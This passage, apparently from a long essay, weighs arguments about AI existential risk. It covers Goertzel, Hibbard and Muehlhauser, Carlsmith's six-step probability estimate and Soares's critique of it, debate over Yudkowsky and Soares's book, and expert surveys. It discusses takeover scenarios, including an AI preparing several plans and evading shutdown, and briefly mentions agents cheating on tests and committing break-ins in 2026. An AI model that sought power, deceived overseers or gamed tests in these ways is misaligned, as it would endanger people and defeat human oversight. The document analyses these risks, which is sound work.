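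Kurzweil's optimism seems to rest mostly on history. People expected nuclear war when he was a child, and it didn't happen. Biologists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and he said in 2017 that abuse of biotechnology had so far harmed nobody. (That depends on what counts as abuse, since Jesse Gelsinger, an American teenager, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999.) These successes show that people can handle dangerous technology with rules and restraint. But nuclear weapons don't look for ways around the rules, as an AI might. There were also several narrow escapes from nuclear war, which were survivable partly because the weapons did nothing while people reconsidered.

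### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel reaches a similar conclusion from his experience building AI. He helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He once held the title of director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, although he says the only research he directed there was on OpenCog, his open-source AGI project.

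Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute told Goertzel that they hoped OpenCog would fail, and one compared going ahead without certainty to committing the Holocaust. He replied in a 2010 essay, available on the IEET website. He used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe people out but objected that nobody had properly argued that it probably would.

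Goertzel found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random would not be friendly to humans, but he doubted that human values are fragile. He argued that they have changed over time, already take many forms, and will keep changing along with AI. He thought people learn values mainly through practice, empathy and experience, and rarely from explicit rules, so the best way to pass values on to an AI would be to interact with it in real life. He admitted that nobody could prove in advance that this would work, but he didn't think a practical AGI could be proven safe anyway.

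His point about learning by example has held up well, since developers now teach models with examples far more than with rules. The evidence that human values are robust is weaker. Those values have varied a great deal, but always in creatures that needed air, food and one another, so we can learn little from their history about how values would change in a mind that needed none of these.

In 2010, Goertzel listed Bostrom among the experts who did not accept the Scary Idea. In 2015, he reviewed Bostrom's book as the most rigorous statement of it. He mocked the orthogonality thesis for relying on what is possible "in principle". He wrote that, in principle, your head could spontaneously reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about this. He argued that it doesn't matter much what a random mind would want, because the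 minds people actually build will start as systems that people have designed, taught and worked with.

This is a good reply to the bare counting argument, and Belrose and Pope later made a similar one with evidence from neural networks. But Goertzel weakened the reply in the same review. He split the view he was criticising into six steps and said he tended to agree with the first four. The fourth is that an AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with different ones. He partly agreed with the fifth, that its eventual goals will probably have little in common with human values.

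If so, a good upbringing might only delay the problem. People's survival would then depend on how a superintelligence that no longer shared their values treated them. Goertzel suggested that it might go elsewhere and leave people alone, but said that we can't know, any more than ants can predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. This uncertainty is a fair objection to near-certainty of doom, but it doesn't support his own estimate that the odds of AGI killing everyone are "not that high".

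Goertzel also questioned whether advanced AIs would try to preserve their goals. If AIs fought for power, he argued, the winners would probably be those willing to create successors quite unlike themselves, because they would have more designs to choose from. Bostrom's account understates this possibility. But such a contest would select whatever was best at gaining power, which gives little reason to expect that kindness taught to early AIs would last. Goertzel considered such a contest unlikely.

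Goertzel's most useful suggestion may be that intelligence needn't involve a fixed goal. He took this from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who describe "open-ended intelligence" as a process of growth and self-organisation. On this view, a person's goals are ideas that come and go and have only a limited influence on what the person does. Many of Bostrom's examples depend on a machine that follows a short instruction literally, such as one that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel thought a system that had absorbed human values from many interactions would be much less likely to do this. Today's language models usually understand what people mean, which supports his view, but the agents that cheated on their tests in 2026 probably also understood what people meant.

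### Raising mind children

On 1 October 2025, Goertzel answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He calls future AIs our "mind children" and says that the most important work is to raise them well. Among his reasons for hope is that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that humans feel compassion for a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. He concludes that, in practice, certain kinds of minds tend to develop certain kinds of values.

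The pattern in mammals has a simpler explanation. Mammals feed their young with milk, so parents that didn't care about their offspring would have left few descendants. Octopuses are among the most intelligent invertebrates, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another. Compassion seems to follow family and social life at least as closely as it follows intelligence.

Goertzel thinks language models also count against the orthogonality thesis, because developers can influence their behaviour through training. But this seems to be evidence for the thesis. When researchers trained GPT-4o on bad examples, it began to act like a villain but could still write fluent answers. If training can change a model's values so much while leaving most of its abilities in place, its values depend on its training rather than on its intelligence. Goertzel is right, though, that being able to train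 models this way makes good values easier to teach.

The comparison with children has a similar weakness. Parents can rely on a child's inborn tendency to love them, copy them and want their approval, and AI developers start with much less help of this kind. Upbringing alone is not enough, since several American families have raised chimpanzees as if they were children, and the chimpanzees did not grow up to behave like people. However, developers have far more power than parents, because training can directly adjust an AI every time it gives a bad answer, and no parent can do this to a child's brain.

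A commenter on Goertzel's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider beneficial AGI impossible. Their prediction is about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel himself believes that language models lack the architecture needed for human-level AGI, and that systems built only to pursue narrow rewards, such as predicting the next word or maximising a company's profit, are less likely to turn out well. His team is building Hyperon, a system meant to be capable of self-understanding, deep reflection and moral agency, and he wants many thousands of people to help govern it. His case for optimism is therefore much stronger for the AI he hopes to build than for those the leading companies sell.

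### Whether a machine that learns human values will adopt them

Hibbard believed that machines could learn human values, and he was more afraid of the people who would own them. He explained why in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), an exchange of messages with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. Hibbard wrote that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation".

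This correctly answers the bare claim, but Hibbard was proposing something more. In terms of the workshop program, he wanted developers to have a machine learn what people value as part of its model *M*, and then to use the result as its scoring function *U*. The machine would pursue human values because its designers had connected what it learned to its scoring function. Muehlhauser thought making that connection was the difficult part. He compared getting the first superintelligence to maximise human values to making the first atomic bomb "explode in the shape of an elephant".

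Hibbard and Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could write down an accurate summary of human values. Hibbard compared the problem to language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules of grammar, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learnt from large amounts of real language did better. The comparison was shrewd in 2012, and language models have since learnt to discuss people's values in great detail from text alone. But they are evidence only that a machine can learn what people value, which Muehlhauser had already granted.

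Hibbard then argued that the method would not need to be perfect to prevent extinction. Every reasonable person considers human extinction the worst possible outcome, so any sensible way of combining people's values should give it the lowest score. An AI with those values might still seek resources, but it would stop before taking enough to cause human extinction.

Muehlhauser disagreed for three reasons. Most people think some fates are worse than death. Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, argue that it would be better if nobody existed. And it is hard to specify what counts as a human.

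The objection about Benatar is weak if the AI averages people's ratings. Suppose people rate extinction on a scale from −100 to 100. If 99 per cent give it −100 and 1 per cent give it 100, the average is −98, and the AI will still avoid extinction.

A very low score for extinction can cause a different problem. Suppose that extinction scores −1,000,000, living freely scores 100 and living under constant guard scores 10. Free people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out, and guarded people have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected scores are

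free: 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −900

guarded: 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 9.

The AI will put everyone under guard, even though it takes into account that people prefer to be free. Muehlhauser mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story about robots ordered to guard people from harm. Hibbard answered that its author had chosen those orders to make the story work, and that a machine with real human values would respect liberty. That is true only if the machine strikes the right balance between liberty and safety.

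Hibbard's method would thus be a good defence against extinction if someone could build it, though not against every future that people would hate. He did not claim to know how to build it. "I do not have a proof of a solution to the technical problem", he wrote, and said he would publish one if he had it. He attributed his disagreement with Muehlhauser to different intuitions.

### Control by a few

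Hibbard was more afraid of an AI that understands its wealthy and powerful owners perfectly and dominates everyone else for their benefit. He thought experts such as Kurzweil underestimated the risks of AI because they considered only whether it would escape human control, a possibility they didn't take seriously, and forgot that a small group might use it to rule.

This can happen only if the AI obeys its owners, which requires someone to have solved much of the alignment problem. Better alignment methods therefore make indifferent AI less likely but could make Hibbard's danger more likely. This is a good reason to worry about both, as Hibbard and Muehlhauser did.

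Rule by a few would be terrible, but it would probably not cause extinction. One reader of the dialogue imagined an AI that served only an exclusive club, whose members cared enough about other people to let them have 0.001 per cent of its resources. That is over 20,000 times Earth's share of the Sun's light. A club that hated everyone else would be the exception. Hibbard noted that some groups wish for the extinction or subjugation of others, and he thought developers might need to filter out such wishes before giving people's values to an AI. But whoever decided what to filter out would have a great deal of power.

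### The work that remains

Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hibbard all call for deliberate work to make AI good, and none of them thinks a superintelligence would serve people without any effort, so they accept much of premise 1 in practice. They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about premise 2 and how difficult that work is.

Their programmes differ considerably. Kurzweil supports alignment research but thinks protecting and improving human governance and social institutions is most important. Hibbard worked on the mathematics of safe goals and wanted a political movement, like those for civil rights and the environment, to make AI benefit everyone. He thought slowing AI down would be impossible because businesses, armies, politicians and doctors had strong reasons to want it. Muehlhauser thought slowing it down would be very hard but not impossible. He suggested persuading a few key researchers to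 change course, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat had when he left the Manhattan Project.

Goertzel's plan in 2010 was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as carefully as their intelligence. Humanity would then choose whether to build a superintelligence, pause because of the risks, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard people against dangerous technology. By 2025 he considered halting development "next to impossible", which removes the option to pause. The plan also requires enough time between early AGI and superintelligence for people to run the experiments and agree on what the results mean. Goertzel expects that gap to be shorter than Kurzweil does.

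## How likely the whole chain is

A person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 74 per cent. People who disagree only slightly about each premise can therefore disagree widely about how likely all six are to be true.

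### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known calculation of this kind. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this would ruin its long-term prospects. He divided this scenario into six steps of his own and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones held.

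Two other sets of numbers make a useful comparison. Nate Soares gave his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, choosing them off the cuff. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, also judged the six steps, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The middle columns of this table move each of Carlsmith's numbers by ten percentage points, or as far as 100 allows:

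| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and understands its situation becomes feasible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 30% | 50% | 58% | 90% |
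| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1.6%** | **13%** | **0.2%** | **69%** |

Moving every number by ten percentage points changes the answer eightfold, and few people could say whether their confidence in such a step is 40 or 50 per cent. Carlsmith knew this, and his low and high guesses for the steps gave totals of about 1 and 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

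As of late 2026, the first two steps look close to certain. AI can outdo the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. If both steps are certain, multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the other four gives about 10 per cent for the whole chain.

The superforecasters thought powerful AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, and harder to make safe. But they were much more hopeful about what would happen next, giving AI that had done a trillion dollars of damage only a 5 per cent chance of going on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, partly because he found their written arguments unpersuasive and because nobody knows how well a forecaster's record on short-term questions carries over to a question about 2070.

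### Steps that depend on one another

The superforecasters also estimated the chance of all six steps directly, at 1 per cent, which is about five times the product of their estimates for the separate steps. Multiplying medians mixes the views of different people, which may explain part of the gap. But Soares had warned of an error, often called the multi-stage fallacy, that also makes the product too low. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 per cent, so six steps give about 1 in 64 and three steps about 1 in 8, whatever the subject.

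The error is largest when the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of six bad steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent, but the true chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%.

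Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first bad step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82 per cent chance of happening and the third has an 89 per cent chance. Soares complains that people rarely raise their later estimates enough.

Carlsmith accepted the general point but thought that some arguments do have many independent parts, whose probabilities should be multiplied. One example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubted that a single hidden cause links his steps, because the difficulty of aligning AI seems to have little to do with when it arrives or how competently governments respond. A three-step version of his argument, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, also came to about 5 per cent.

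Soares's numbers for those three steps were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether developers will deploy unsafe AI and whether people could recover if they did, and very little about timing. Replacing Carlsmith's number for timing with Soares's raises Carlsmith's total only to 6 per cent, while replacing the other two raises it to 59 per cent.

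On whether people could recover from an AI disaster, Soares thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. He argues that abilities can arrive suddenly as thinking improves, since a million hours of work by six-year-olds can't replace 100,000 hours by trained software engineers. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith replies that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still had a large effect on nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but thinks an AI is unlikely to be capable of that much damage without being able to kill everyone.

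The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 did far less damage than either of them had in mind. Development continued afterwards, which fits Soares's expectation, but this is weak evidence about how people would respond to millions of deaths.

### Treating disaster as the default

Soares prefers to ask what has to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity can survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be modest might give these chances of 50, 75 and 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, so disaster looks likely, even though the same modest habits made it look unlikely when the question was what has to go wrong.

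The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that people would survive only if all three conditions were met. Carlsmith pointed out that they might survive otherwise, for example if alignment were easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve. If there were a 50 per cent chance of surviving when any of the three were missing, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to 61 per cent.

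The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how safeguards combine. Suppose there are three safeguards, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance of disaster is 12.5 per cent if any one of them is enough to save everyone, and 87.5 per cent if all three must work.

The argument from indifference has six premises, and if any one of them is false for a single AI, people are safe from that AI by this route to extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe one way this could happen, the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people have given it human values. They doubt that story, but someone who rejects it could still hope that people would keep the AI under control.

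But there will be more than one AI. An alignment method that works for one company's AI does not protect people from a rival's AI built without it, unless the safe AI can stop the dangerous one. Eli Lifland's related complaint, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, is that Carlsmith focuses on avoiding a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A steady risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to 59 per cent between 2026 and 2070. If people learnt enough to halve the risk every year, the total would stay below 4 per cent.

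### The case for near-certainty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is the strongest statement of the view that disaster is the default outcome. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and reject the book's conclusion, say it comes closer than any other text to a canonical case for AI doom. The title leaves out some conditions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in his *Book Review* that the claim is about superintelligence built under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. He agrees with the claim if "probably" is added.

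Yudkowsky and Soares do not multiply the probabilities of separate steps, because they claim to know the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. Somebody playing chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They think we can likewise predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that the book's story strings together improbable events, such as an AI making biological weapons and blackmailing people without the authorities noticing. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz answers that the story shows only one way things might go, and that its AI prepares several plans in case some fail. If an AI has ten independent plans, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one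 succeeds is 89 per cent. If each failure also carries a 30 per cent risk that people notice and shut the AI down for good, that chance falls to 45 per cent. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger the more often a superintelligence would get caught.

The chess comparison, even if sound, would support only premise 4, that a superintelligence could take what it wanted. The book also has to show that the AI would want something fatal to humans and would not bother to spare anyone. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book does not explain why humans keep monkeys around. The arguments about slight kindness give some support to this objection, which is aimed at premise 6.

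Other critics focused on the condition about present techniques. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is sympathetic to the book's conditional claim but objects when people conclude from it that everyone will die. That conclusion follows only if superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. Suppose it would have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone in such a world and a 20 per cent chance in a better-prepared one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is 55 per cent. AI agents had begun to do useful alignment research by 2026, so the world is changing, but nobody knows whether it is changing enough.

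Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found Yudkowsky and Soares's book less coherent than their earlier writing. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she argued that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically different from the systems before it, because with more gradual progress people can learn from weaker systems. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the book's story doesn't rapidly improve itself, and that the argument doesn't need it to. Even with gradual progress, there must be a first AI that could defeat humanity, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods tested on weaker systems to fail on that one. Confidence in this prediction should depend on how well alignment training carries over to new situations, and experiments so far have given mixed results.

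### MacAskill and the answer from the authors' institute

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, is worried about AI takeover but thinks the book greatly overstates its likelihood. One of his main arguments was that developers can test AI systems in many different situations, which evolution could not do with humans. A commenter replied that developers can't test an AI in the situation that matters most, when it could actually take over. MacAskill also said that the worldwide halt the book proposes is extremely unlikely to happen and could be harmful, since stopping the leading companies could let others catch up.

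Rob Bensinger, who works with both authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended the book in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said it claims that today's alignment research is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. He also argued that many things must go right for a race to superintelligence to end well, so multiplying probabilities lowers the chance of a good outcome too. On his argument, if nobody can be more than 90 per cent sure that all of them will go right, the race has at least a 10 per cent chance of ruining the world.

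MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin. He put takeover risk at "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and his own estimate has been between 1 and 10 per cent. He favours trying many measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He is optimistic partly because he expects a milder acceleration in AI progress than others do. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years do now, although he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of much more progress than that.

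In the same discussion, MacAskill said the difference between a 10 per cent risk and near-certainty matters in practice, because people may give up if they believe that only a decades-long ban can save humanity and that governments will never agree to one. He had recently failed to interest a very rich potential donor in AI safety because the donor thought it just meant stopping AI. A reader replied that small measures aren't worth much if they leave the risk above 50 per cent.

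Bensinger later accepted that MacAskill was more worried than he had thought. He thought they agreed on the claims most relevant to policy, such as that a slowdown would be good in principle, and that this agreement mattered more than the exact risk. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised the much stronger claim that everyone would almost certainly die, and failed to justify it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, has argued that the book's thesis is about what superintelligence would do, and that it doesn't specify how confident readers should be.

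Harms's distinction is real, but it doesn't answer the title's critics, because a flat prediction that everyone will die invites readers to be nearly sure of it. If the evidence supports a 30 per cent chance of extinction, that would still be an excellent reason not to build a superintelligence, but it wouldn't justify the prediction. Ben Goertzel likewise accepted that nobody can rule out extinction but rejected the leap from there to "everybody dies".

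### What researchers believe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey of AI researchers on this question, which Grace and colleagues conducted in autumn 2023. All 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome through humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 per cent.

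The second question covered only part of the risk in the first, so its answer should have been no higher. Presumably the mention of losing control made the danger easier to imagine. The survey is good evidence that many researchers took the risk seriously in 2023, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one, and its respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2026.

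Many experts may also have given an opinion without knowing the main arguments. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Even so, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about AI safety ideas. Learning about these ideas might make them worry more, but people who already find the danger far-fetched have less reason to read about it.

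Specialists in existential risk tend to be worried before they enter the field, which may bias their estimates upwards. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of the field's leaders gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared forecasters who were worried about AI with sceptical ones. It found that the two groups disagreed less about the risk over longer periods, so some of their dispute seems to be about when disaster might come.

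Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the most widely discussed recent estimate. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger wrote that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about a superintelligence that AI might create by building smarter versions of itself. METR also judged current risk to be low, mainly because today's models are limited.

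Hubinger knows more than most people about how alignment research is going, and his admission that Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control is informative even to readers who doubt his number. But there are no past superintelligences to check that number against. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside an AI company can use "10 per cent" to mean that they are enormously uncertain about an unprecedented technology.

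### How much of this is death through indifference

Most of these figures cover far more than the argument from indifference. Axios describes "doom" as a catch-all that includes people using AI to make biological weapons. Dario Amodei's 25 per cent was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, while Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent was for AI causing extinction by any route. The survey by Grace and colleagues and the survey of the 2026 meeting both include futures in which people survive but are disempowered. One person at the meeting put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Hubinger's figure is for everyone dying, but it covers both an AI that uses up what people need and one that kills them to protect its plans.

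Carlsmith's estimate is just as broad. In his last step, he considers whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe, not whether anyone would die. He lists indifference to people's food, water, air and climate as one of the ways an AI might overcome them, along with weapons, surveillance and attacks on infrastructure.

If Carlsmith's first two steps are certain, his next three give a 10.4 per cent chance that AI disempowers humanity. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that industrial expansion would kill everyone in 15 per cent of takeovers. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 1.6 per cent chance of extinction from indifference alone. On the same assumption about the first two steps, Soares's numbers give an 81 per cent chance of disempowerment. He would probably also reject Greenblatt's 15 per cent as much too low, because he doubts that an AI would care about people even slightly in the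 right way.
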